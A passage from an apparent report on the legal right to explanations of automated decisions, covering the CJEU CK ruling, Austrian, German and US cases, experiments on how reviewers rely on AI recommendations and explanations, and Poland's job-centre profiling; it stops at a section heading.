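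The Vienna court asked the CJEU what makes information "meaningful" under Article 15 of the GDPR, and whether the information must let CK contest the decision effectively. It also asked whether she must be able to verify what the agency tells her, and what should happen when a company claims a trade secret.

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that an affected person can require a concise, intelligible and easily accessible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach a result, such as a credit profile. The ruling largely settled the academic dispute over Article 15 in favour of the broad reading, because the judges recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the system works and the result it produced. They reasoned mainly from the purpose of the right. People who don't understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively express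 their view of it or contest it, as Article 22(3) entitles them to do.

The judges held that a company does not meet this standard by merely sending a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A customer without mathematical training could have the complete algorithm and still not know why the operator refused her, and she might never find the step that mattered in a list of several hundred. The company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

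A formula may still be part of a good explanation. Our lender's formula is not very complex, so the lender could probably comply by sending it to the loan applicant with her own figures filled in.

For credit profiles, the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is in effect a counterfactual explanation, so the loan applicant could truthfully be told that a higher income would have changed the result, without being told about the missed payment that the bureau recorded by mistake. In *The Hollow Explanation*, SmarterArticles (2026) worries that companies will produce explanations that are correct and legally defensible but almost useless to the people who receive them.

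Two other parts of the judgment reduce this danger. The lender must let her understand which of her data it used, and her general right to access those data lets her check that they are correct. She could therefore find the missed payment in her record and ask what her score would have been without it. But the judges did not say that the person may choose which change the company calculates.

The judges also gave CK less power to verify the explanation than the Vienna court had wanted, and they did not adopt the expert's list. But they held that if the agency's actual assessment differed from the good rating it reported to her, the agency must explain the difference. A false explanation would break the law because it would not describe the procedure "actually applied", but CK would probably still need a regulator or a court to prove it false.

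A company that believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the protected information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. Companies can no longer make this decision themselves, but the affected person may still have to trust an official who has seen information withheld from her.

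### What happened afterwards in Austria and Germany

It is unclear whether CK ever received a proper explanation. On 28 May 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in the case of a man who had complained in December 2018, a ruling that could be mistaken for the end of CK's case. Both complaints were apparently about the same agency, since in each case the agency merged with another company on 29 September 2021.

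The agency had denied making automated decisions about him. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, it came out only in court that the agency had sent other companies a score of 2.02 and a "traffic light" score of 2 for him, both indicating very good creditworthiness.

The agency's other disclosures appear in the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *TE Bvwg Beschluss 2024/7/1 W108 2230691-1* (2024), an order that paused the man's case until the CJEU had ruled on CK's. The agency told the court that its score drew on payment history, debt collection, insolvency, data about associated companies, and characteristics such as age and vocational training. Income, payment behaviour and line of business counted most. The agency assumed that young people were more likely to default and scored them accordingly. It called the detailed calculation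 a trade secret.

This is much more informative than "equal weighting", and a young person could use it to object to the role of age. But he could not learn from it how much his age had worsened his score, or whether a different occupation would have made up for it.

The court rejected the agency's claim of secrecy because the agency had not said what was secret, and had not submitted it for examination despite repeated requests. It ordered the agency to explain the scoring within four weeks, almost six and a half years after the man complained.

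Austria's highest administrative court has since made the right to an explanation harder to use. On 11 June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) ruled on a case in which a mail-order company had requested a man's credit score in April 2019. A lower court had found it sufficient that the company could automatically refuse to let customers pay by invoice or in instalments if their score was too low. The credit agency appealed, questioning whether it owed an explanation because it might "somehow, somewhere, at some point" have contributed to an automated decision. The judges agreed, holding that Article 15(1)(h), the provision on automated decisions, applies only if somebody took a specific decision that relied heavily on the score and significantly affected the person. The lower court had not established that anybody had taken such a decision.

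The loan applicant could meet this test because she saw the refusal on her screen. A shopper who never sees the option to pay by invoice may not realise that it was withheld. As Rijo pointed out, most people learn of an automated decision by making an access request, so some of them will now have to show that a decision exists before they can get the information that would reveal it.

PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* describes another credit agency case that the court decided on the same day. A man had argued that the general statistics used to calculate his score were his personal data, because the agency had selected them by his age and place of residence. The judges disagreed because such figures can be the same for many people. His score remains personal data. The judges did not decide whether the agency must disclose the statistics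 when it explains the logic of a decision. Until a court decides this, an agency could show someone everything it has recorded about him but withhold the default rate it assumes for his neighbourhood.

Regulators have been more willing to act where a refusal is easy to prove. The Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), considered a complaint from August 2024 against the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. noyb, the privacy group that represented the complainant, reports in *Austrian authority forbids unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870* (2025) that the agency's automated rating had prevented the person from getting an energy contract. The authority found the rating unlawful, reprimanded both companies for their lack of transparency and ordered them to explain their decisions comprehensibly.

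In Germany, the Wiesbaden court held that SCHUFA must give the complainant in the SCHUFA case an individual explanation of her score, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. She had first complained in October 2018.

German regulators have also imposed fines. In 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software rejected a credit card application from a man with a good credit score and a regular high income. When he asked why, the bank described its scoring only in general terms and refused to explain his case. Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 for similar failures towards several customers. These fines show that an organisation can be punished for withholding individual reasons, but they give little guidance on how good the reasons must be, because neither company had seriously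 tried to give any.

### Houston's teachers and Idaho's care budgets

Two American cases show what people can achieve by challenging the whole system instead of asking about one result. Both relied on the constitutional right to due process, which was also the basis of *Goldberg v. Kelly*. This right binds only public bodies, but it applies whether or not a decision was solely automated, so a public employer cannot avoid it by having an official sign the dismissal letter.

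The Houston school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved, and used the ratings in deciding whom to dismiss. The software company SAS calculated the improvement scores and kept its equations and source code secret. The district did not check the scores itself, and told teachers that correcting one mistake would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the entire district, which might change everyone else's scores.

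In May 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial. The judge reasoned that data-entry errors or faulty code could have produced a wrong score, and that the teachers had no meaningful way to find out. The judge also held that SAS was entitled to its trade secrets, but that if the secrecy was incompatible with due process, the proper remedy was to stop the district from using the scores for such decisions. The parties settled in October, before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

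*K.W. v. Armstrong* was a class action by adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho. The state used a formula to set their budgets for care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Many budgets fell sharply, and the letters announcing the cuts did not adequately explain them. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret.

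Once the claimants' lawyers had obtained the formula, they could show that the state had built it on poor data and had discarded many of the original records as unreliable. In March 2016 a federal judge held that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated due process. An accurate letter about one person's budget would probably not have revealed these problems, because it could have listed the right inputs and weights without showing that the weights had no sound basis.

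An individual explanation like the one CK asked for would therefore have been of limited use in Idaho. Conversely, the lawyers in the Idaho case could have examined a credit formula for months without learning that the bureau had recorded one applicant's payment wrongly. The American route is also expensive, since it took a class action and expert witnesses to find out what was wrong.

### The reviewer has no corresponding right

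Only CK has a right to the explanation. If she had asked the phone operator to have a person review its refusal, the employee handling her request could not have used Article 15 to question Dun & Bradstreet, because that article gives rights only to the person the data is about. The Consumer Credit Directive and Article 86 of the AI Act likewise provide for explanations to the consumer or affected person.

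The reviewer's access to information depends mostly on other arrangements. If the operator had built the scoring system itself, it could give the reviewer the documentation. Because it bought the score, the reviewer depends on what the contract with the agency allows. From December 2027, the AI Act's rules on human oversight should help with high-risk systems, but a score that follows simple rules written entirely by people may not count as an AI system. In that case, no specific provision guarantees the reviewer any information about how the score was produced.

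After the SCHUFA judgment, CK might also have demanded a review from the agency, arguing that its score was itself the decision. The agency's employee could examine the calculation but could not make the operator offer her a contract, and the operator's employee, who could offer one, might know nothing about the calculation. The same problem arose in Houston, where a district official who wanted to take a teacher's complaint seriously could not recalculate the score.

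Arguably, the right to contest a decision already requires the organisation to inform its reviewer. The CJEU held that people need reasons to contest a decision effectively. If CK objects that the agency misjudged her income, a reviewer who doesn't know whether income affected the score cannot assess her objection, however well CK herself understands the decision. A review by such a person is also hardly the "suitable" safeguard that Article 22(3) requires.

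The counterargument is that the GDPR sets out rights to information in some detail but never mentions the reviewer, whereas EU legislators wrote into the AI Act that overseers should understand a system. This argument from the wording is reasonable but not strong. The AI Act came eight years later and deals with the design and use of systems in general, so its more explicit wording does not prove that legislators meant the earlier right to have no substance.

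A better objection is that a reviewer who makes a fresh decision has less need of the system's reasons. This holds only if the phone operator lets its employee ignore the score and the employee has documents such as CK's payslips and bank statements. An employee who only checks whether the score was right still needs the system's reasons.

CK could also forward the explanation she receives to the reviewer. That might be enough to correct a wrong entry, but the quality of the review would then depend on whether she requested an explanation, received it in time and understood which part to forward. A concise letter to a customer may also leave out information that only the reviewer needs, such as error rates.

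The most defensible conclusion is that the reviewer must know at least as much as the organisation has to tell the affected person. Otherwise, the reviewer could understand the decision less well than the person objecting to it. The CJEU's reasoning supports this minimum, although the court did not have to consider it because CK had asked for information, not a review. The judgment supports a right to the technical documentation or to error rates much less strongly.

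### Secrecy, gaming and cost

Credit agencies do risk revealing their formulas when they explain their scores. If three applicants with suitably different records compare their data and exact scores under our lender's formula, they can work out its starting value and both weights with school algebra. A competitor could do the same. Real scores have many more inputs, but a company that sends out thousands of exact explanations may gradually reveal much of its model.

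This is a reason to limit what an applicant receives, as the procedure from CK's case allows a regulator or court to do, but a poor reason to keep information from a reviewer. Companies routinely trust their employees with trade secrets, and an agency could require a lender's reviewers to sign a confidentiality agreement. Secrets remain legally protected as long as their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. EU trade secrets law provides a model for court proceedings, in which a judge may restrict secret documents to a small group that includes at least one person from each side and their lawyers.

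Companies also fear that people will game a system once they understand it. Suppose people who apply for loans after midnight default more often, and the lender's model uses this pattern. If the lender tells applicants, they will apply at noon and be no more likely to repay. The concern is stronger for fraud detection, where a precise explanation could help future fraudsters avoid detection.

The argument about gaming is much weaker for the inputs that the Austrian agency described. People cannot change their age, and someone who pays off arrears in response to an explanation has done what lenders want. Even where gaming is a danger, it justifies withholding only the particular detail, and only from the public. Telling a reviewer about the midnight rule does not help anyone evade it, and she may be the only person able to notice that the applicant works night shifts.

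The cost of informed review is harder to dismiss, because somebody has to read the file, understand the score and answer the applicant. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong. If an informed reviewer spends 20 minutes on each refusal and costs €40 an hour, reviewing them all costs about €13,300. She corrects 60 wrong refusals, at about €220 each. If only 50 people ask for a review and 40% of them were wrongly refused, the cost falls to about €670 and she corrects 12, at about €56 each. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of preparing documentation and training. They suggest that a lender can afford informed review of complaints, even if it cannot afford it for every refusal.

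## Experiments on reviewers who see algorithmic recommendations and explanations

The cost estimate for informed review was based on a hypothetical reviewer who reverses 60% of wrong refusals and 2% of right ones. Researchers can measure actual reversal rates in experiments, because they choose the cases and know in advance which of the system's recommendations are wrong.

### How the experiments work

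In the standard design, participants judge a series of cases with known answers, such as whether a student passed a course. One group works alone, another also sees a system's recommendation, and a third sees the recommendation with an explanation. Comparing the first two groups gives the effect of the recommendation, and comparing the last two gives the effect of adding an explanation. Some recent studies have no group that works alone, so they can measure only the effect of adding an explanation.

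*Beyond AI advice* (2026) draws on two ways of measuring how readily people follow a system. In some experiments, participants answer first, then see the recommendation and may change their answer. Researchers count how often those who disagreed with the system switch to its answer. In other experiments, participants see the recommendation from the start, and researchers infer its influence by comparing their answers with those of people who worked without it. The second method is closer to the review of a loan refusal, since the reviewer usually knows the result before opening the file.

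Overall accuracy is a poor measure of review. If the system is right in 90% of cases, a participant who always agrees with it is also right in 90%, even without reading anything. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. The system wrongly refused the loan applicant, so what matters to her is how often people override wrong recommendations. This is the probability c from the arithmetic of review, and it should be read alongside f, the share of correct recommendations that people override.

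A participant who accepts a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake alone, so to demonstrate automation bias, researchers have to show that people do worse on such cases with the recommendation than without it. This is seldom possible outside the laboratory. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that the unbiased outcome is often uncertain, and concludes that expert testimony is currently the only workable way to prove that the bias occurred.

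### Explanations that make people agree more

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none was a dealer or professional appraiser. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, technical data and a recommendation from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts had set the correct answers, and the researchers selected listings so that the model was correct on three-quarters of them. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. The other three groups also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts (one based on the photographs and one on the technical data), or both.

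| What participants saw | Share of wrong advice they overrode (c) | Share of correct advice they overrode (f) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 44% | 32% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 36% | 28% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 40% | 28% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 35% | 23% | 66.9% |

Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have been right about 75% of the time, and all four groups did worse than that. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since every group overrode wrong recommendations at a higher rate than correct ones. But with a quarter of the recommendations wrong, overriding improves accuracy only if the rate for wrong recommendations is more than three times the rate for correct ones, and here it was at most 1.6 times.

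Explanations did not noticeably improve participants' ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice. Across the groups, explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy rose by about 2.9 percentage points, mainly because participants saw three correct recommendations for every wrong one.

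That gain would be smaller if reviewers saw only decisions that people had contested. If 40% of the people who asked for a review had been wrongly refused, the same changes in behaviour would raise accuracy by only about 1.9 points. If more than two-thirds had been wrongly refused, explanations would make reviewers less accurate.

The separate verdicts did clearer harm. Participants who saw them overrode only 35.8% of wrong advice, while those who did not overrode 41.9%. They were reassured when the photographs and the technical data led to the same verdict, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that the model was wrong just as often when the verdicts agreed as when they differed. Seeing the verdicts conflict didn't change what people decided. A lender that shows its reviewer two scores computed by related methods could falsely reassure the reviewer in the same way.

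Language models can also write explanations in fluent prose, and many reviewers are likely to receive them in this form in future. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 320 online participants, who predicted either whether a person's income exceeded a threshold or whether a student had passed a course. Each participant saw a table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. A quarter saw only these, while the others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

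Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw a neutral explanation followed the model more often than people who saw only its prediction, but agreement with wrong predictions seems to have risen at least as much as agreement with right ones. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the rest, but it fits the used-car result. The extremely persuasive style did not increase agreement further, and participants who read it took longer to decide. The problem can therefore arise from an ordinary, neutral explanation, without anyone writing manipulative text.

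*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, the kind that an organisation might well pass to a human. The model was wrong on 76 of them. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. The assistance therefore helped less on the questions where people needed it most, though this is not evidence that it harmed their judgement on them.

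The results vary, however. One of the three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* used the RAVEN reasoning task. Seeing the AI's prediction made people more accurate, but adding an explanation made them more confident without making them any more accurate. In another task, the people who received explanations agreed most often with correct predictions and recovered most often from wrong ones. An explanation can therefore improve c in some tasks.

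### When an explanation helps people to catch a mistake

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of product reviews and answer law school admission test questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Two years earlier, Malin Eiband and colleagues had tested explanations that contained no information. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food, and those who got an empty explanation trusted the prototype about as much as those who got a real one. The study measured trust rather than decisions, and its sample was tiny, but it is sometimes cited as proof that any explanation will make people accept wrong outputs. The used-car experiment is better evidence for that claim, because in it an uninformative agreement between two verdicts changed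 what people decided.

In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported on five experiments, most of them involving mazes, with 731 people in total. An AI suggested which exit a maze led to, and its explanation could show the route. People who received an explanation accepted fewer wrong suggestions in difficult mazes, but it made little difference in easy ones. The researchers argued that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of solving the problem themselves and the benefit of being right. In a hard maze, following a marked route takes much less effort than finding one.

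These findings are compatible. A maze contains everything a reviewer needs to check the suggested route, so the reviewer can see when a wrong explanation leads into a wall. An explanation of a credit score makes it easy to check the file, but no easier to check whether the information in it is true.

Later studies mostly support this reading. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, evidence without the AI's verdict helped people more reliably than the verdict with an explanation. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked applications for default judgments, which a court can grant when a defendant fails to respond, and caught most of their AI assistant's mistakes. These reviewers worked through a list of specific requirements, so each recommendation was about something fairly definite.

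But access to outside information is not always enough. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a language model was usually but not always right, and then let them check its answers online. Participants became more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong. People who look for support for a conclusion they expect to be true can generally find some. For example, a reviewer who calls the credit bureau to confirm the missed payment will be told that it is on record.

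Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people with a chatbot had outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. They concluded that the participants probably succeeded in part because they already knew the answers to some questions that the model couldn't answer. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. The people who improved on the AI may therefore have used their own knowledge rather than detected flaws in its reasoning. Reviewers of credit decisions rarely have any prior knowledge of the applicant to use in this way.

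### What the pooled results add

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the usual baseline for this field, pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating content tended to show gains. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse.

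The overall loss is measured against whichever of the two was better, often the AI, so it does not mean that AI assistance made people worse at their tasks. Recchia and colleagues also note that the loss disappears when only experiments from 2022 and 2023 are counted. But the pattern is awkward for laws that require human review, because adding a person did the most harm in the situation Bainbridge described, where people check a machine that outperforms them.

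*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same body of research and attributed part of the poor result to the design of the experiments. In most of them, participants did not find out after each case whether they had been right, so they could not learn when to distrust the system. Human–AI combinations did relatively better in the studies that gave such feedback. However, Marusich and colleagues gave feedback after every decision, and explanations still did not make people more accurate. Feedback is also hard to provide in lending, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

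The best summary of the effect of explanations is *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), which pools results from 27 articles. People who saw a recommendation and an explanation did better than people who had no help by about half a standard deviation, and better than people who saw only the recommendation by 0.09 standard deviations. In the used-car experiment, where participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, the smaller difference would be about one percentage point.

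Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, partly from how the researchers assigned people to groups. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but 0.05 and not statistically significant in those with a low risk. The effect was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples of similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the differences between these kinds of explanation could be due to chance.

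Haag's figures combine cases where the system was right with cases where it was wrong, so an average near zero could hide an improvement in catching mistakes that is offset by more errors when the system was right. Recent experiments that separate the two suggest that the opposite is more common, with explanations improving people's accuracy when the system is right but leaving it unchanged or reducing it when the system is wrong. Since most systems are right more often than wrong, overall accuracy can make explanations look more useful for catching mistakes than they are. The evidence is now good enough to reject the assumption that explanations generally make people better at finding a system's mistakes. They may still help in tasks where a person can check each reason against independent facts.

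### Recruiters and lenders with a discriminatory system

Tasks involving used cars and student grades differ greatly from human review of a loan. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a more relevant experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports it in full.

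The applicants were drawn from 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to return. Each professional saw 12 pairs of these people and chose which person in each pair to hire or lend to. The recruiters' pay depended on how many sums their chosen worker got right, and the lenders' pay on how much their borrower returned.

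About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The interface also used LIME to show how each characteristic had raised or lowered the grade. The researchers told the people using the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

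This warning made no visible difference. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, that the professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. Without any system, the professionals had tended to favour women over men. This preference disappeared with the fair system, while the generic one led them to discriminate against women and against Italians.

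The professionals often overrode both systems. Even when the system graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. As a result, they earned no more than people who worked without a system, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the grades. A regulator who saw only the override rate would have concluded that the reviewers were independent. But their overrides did not remove the system's bias from the results, because they did not specifically override the discriminatory recommendations.

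Gaudeul and colleagues measured discrimination across many choices, so their experiment does not give a value for c. It also gave participants a reason to accept the bias, because their pay depended on performance, and the generic system predicted performance more accurately than the fair one on the data used to build it. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees described their role as representing their employer and were not inclined to challenge its guidelines. Real recruiters and lenders may well think the same way, in which case the reviewer and the affected person would disagree about what counts as a mistake.

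Deference was much stronger in an American experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 members of the public screen résumés for 16 occupations. For each job, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Two white candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates were about equally well qualified, and the fifth candidate was unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control which group the AI favoured and how strongly.

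Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they saw no recommendations or neutral ones. The estimated chance that a participant would choose mostly white candidates was 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates for well-paid jobs, and 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates for those jobs. When the bias was more moderate, participants chose white candidates at almost exactly the rate at which the AI recommended them. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices considerably in some conditions.

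The 90% figure is easy to overinterpret because the four qualified candidates were deliberately alike. Participants had little reason not to use the recommendation to break the tie, and no single choice was a mistake. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment chose between applicants who differed, and they could lose money by choosing badly. These differences probably explain part of the gap between the two experiments' results, although the participants also differed in nationality and expertise.

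The American result is still a serious problem for review because each choice looks defensible and the discrimination appears only across many choices. Even a careful reviewer who considers one file at a time cannot see that pattern. The loan applicant's missed payment, by contrast, is an error that somebody could find in her own records.

### Whether officials follow algorithms selectively

Reviewers might also follow a system mainly when it confirms what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In the second, participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat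 and Busuioc call this "selective adherence".

The effect did not reappear in the third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of families for fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it, and the effect may simply be weak. The comparison with a human expert also captures only part of the danger in review, because people might defer equally to an algorithm and an expert and be wrong to defer to either.

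Other evidence is mixed. Also in 2023, Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen reported an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement, and explanations did not increase their trust. Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude in their conference paper that people followed the discriminatory system more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. But they estimate that the professionals' own preferences had about the same influence with either system as without one.

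Selective adherence would matter a great deal if it proved common. Officials who override an algorithm only when they disagree with it can correct its mistakes if their own judgement is good. But if they share its prejudices, they will correct the errors they object to and leave those that harm people they already distrust.

### How review and explanations look to the person affected

In the experiments described so far, participants act as reviewers. In others, participants imagine being refused, and usually read a short description of a decision and rate how fair it seems.

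In a 2022 study, Henrietta Lyons and colleagues had people choose between ways to review an algorithmic decision. The options varied in who conducted the review, how it worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part, and a quick result. They also rated human review with participation as the fairest process. Their reasons included dignity, the hope that someone would fully understand their situation, and the belief that such a review gave them the best chance of a favourable outcome.

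Their last reason is an empirical prediction, and the evidence on reviewers supports it only to a limited extent. A reviewer who sees the refusal and a fluent explanation, but has no new facts, may be quite unlikely to reverse it. People who bring new evidence have more reason to hope for a reversal, which may be why participation mattered to them.

In 2023, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues gave 267 people a loan scenario and separately varied whether it included an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the decision. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the option to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either. Perhaps a right to challenge the decision gives people something to do, while review by an employee they never meet does little to reassure them.

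Neither study varied how good the review was. The participants never asked for a review or saw whether it corrected anything, so their ratings could only reflect how it was described. An organisation can therefore make a decision seem fairer by offering an appeal, even if the people handling appeals reverse nothing. An explanation can have the same effect even if it leaves out the false missed payment. But the participants were reacting to imaginary refusals. A real applicant might be much less charitable after waiting a month for a letter that repeats the first one, and people who lose an appeal could be angrier than people who never had one.

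### What the laboratory leaves out

Most participants in these experiments are members of the public working online for small sums. Mishra and colleagues, for example, paid £2.50 for about 17 minutes, regardless of how well people judged the cars. Professionals might take more care and know more, but the Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that expertise does not reliably solve the problem. In a study described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's assessments moved the radiologists' own assessments closer to them, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average.

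Experiments also include far more errors than reviewers normally encounter. Experimenters need enough wrong recommendations to measure c, so the AI is often wrong in a quarter of the cases or more. At work, a reviewer may go for days without finding a wrong refusal if only 2% are wrong. In a 2005 experiment on visual search, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If reviewing files works similarly, laboratory results overstate how vigilant reviewers are at work.

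Boredom has a similar effect, and a 20-minute experiment barely captures it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave 12 experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this both ineffective and frustrating. The experts had agreed to spend an afternoon on the task, and an employee who does it every day has more reason to stop looking closely.

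The effect of working for an employer is harder to predict. A loan officer whose manager tracks and asks about every override has a reason to agree with the algorithm that online participants lack, while an official who might have to defend a decision in court has a reason to check it. People who have used a tool for years also have disagreements with it that participants do not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk scores in criminal courts, mostly American, and find that judges often override the scores, which have had at most modest effects on decisions. Deference in the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to how a particular profession will behave. The frequent overrides also do not show that judges override the right scores.

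## How reviewers have behaved in deployed systems

Unlike researchers who run experiments, a job centre or a police force has no list of the system's mistakes. It usually knows how often its staff changed the system's output, and sometimes how long they took, but not which changes were right. However, its reviewers are real employees with managers and backlogs, and their decisions have consequences.

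### Job counsellors in Poland

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, and nobody could appeal against their profile. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of training, subsidies and other support. About a third of the unemployed were placed in the third profile, which excluded them from the regular programmes, and job centres seldom ran the special programmes meant for them.

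A counsellor interviewed each person, entered the answers in an on-screen questionnaire, and then accepted or changed the profile that the software calculated. According to ministry figures cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles. A later study by the same researchers put the share higher, but below 4%.

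The counsellors had to work fast, as there was on average one for every 234 unemployed people. The software filled in eight of the 24 answers from existing records, which left 16 questions for the interview. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question, and in 2015 most took no more than four minutes.

Other figures suggest that the counsellors did not trust the software too much, and that many probably accepted its results despite considering it poor. Almost half of them had changed a profile at least once. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes an official evaluation in which 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% thought the system should change.

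The government decided to abolish profiling by December 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal had ruled against it the year before. The Tribunal ruled on procedural grounds, because parliament had not specified in a statute which personal data the system could use. It did not rule on the quality of the counsellors' review.

### What a 0.58% override rate can prove

Reviewers can correct a mistake only by overriding the decision, so the share of mistakes they correct is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. Counsellors in Poland changed 58 of every 10,000 profiles, an override rate of 0.58%. Nobody knows how many of the profiles were wrong, so calculating this limit requires assuming an error rate.

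| Assumed error rate | Wrong profiles per 10,000 | Most that counsellors can have corrected | Highest possible c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 58 | 5.8% |
| 1% | 100 | 58 | 58% |

If 10% of profiles were wrong, the review was close to worthless. If only 1% were wrong, counsellors might have caught mistakes about as well as the informed reviewer in the earlier example, who caught 60%. The override rate is the same in both cases, so it cannot by itself prove that counsellors were rubber-stamping the profiles.

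An error rate as low as 1% is hard to believe. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and said it could lead to discrimination. It is also unclear what would count as a wrong profile. Internal ministry documents show that, partly for economic reasons, officials adjusted the scoring formula until about 60% of people fell into the second profile and 20% into each of the others. The software could therefore work as designed and still give someone a profile that didn't match the help they needed.

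The override rate also misses changes that counsellors made earlier in the process. One question about what made it difficult for the person to find work offered 22 answers, none of which was homelessness. Counsellors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that they ticked something close, such as "too much competition" or "health restrictions". Another strategy was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. The software recorded a changed profile as an override, but it could not record that a counsellor had knowingly ticked an inexact answer.

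Some counsellors may have corrected mistakes this way, in which case the true c could exceed the limits in the table. But counsellors could also do harm, and the third profile offered the least support. The unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, so could not object to them.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises research on child welfare caseworkers who were legally required to use several algorithms. One of them scored children's mental health needs, and the score affected how much foster parents were paid. Good foster homes were scarce, so caseworkers often manipulated the scores to raise the pay. An agency that counted only overrides would have missed this.

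### Spanish police officers, who can only raise the score

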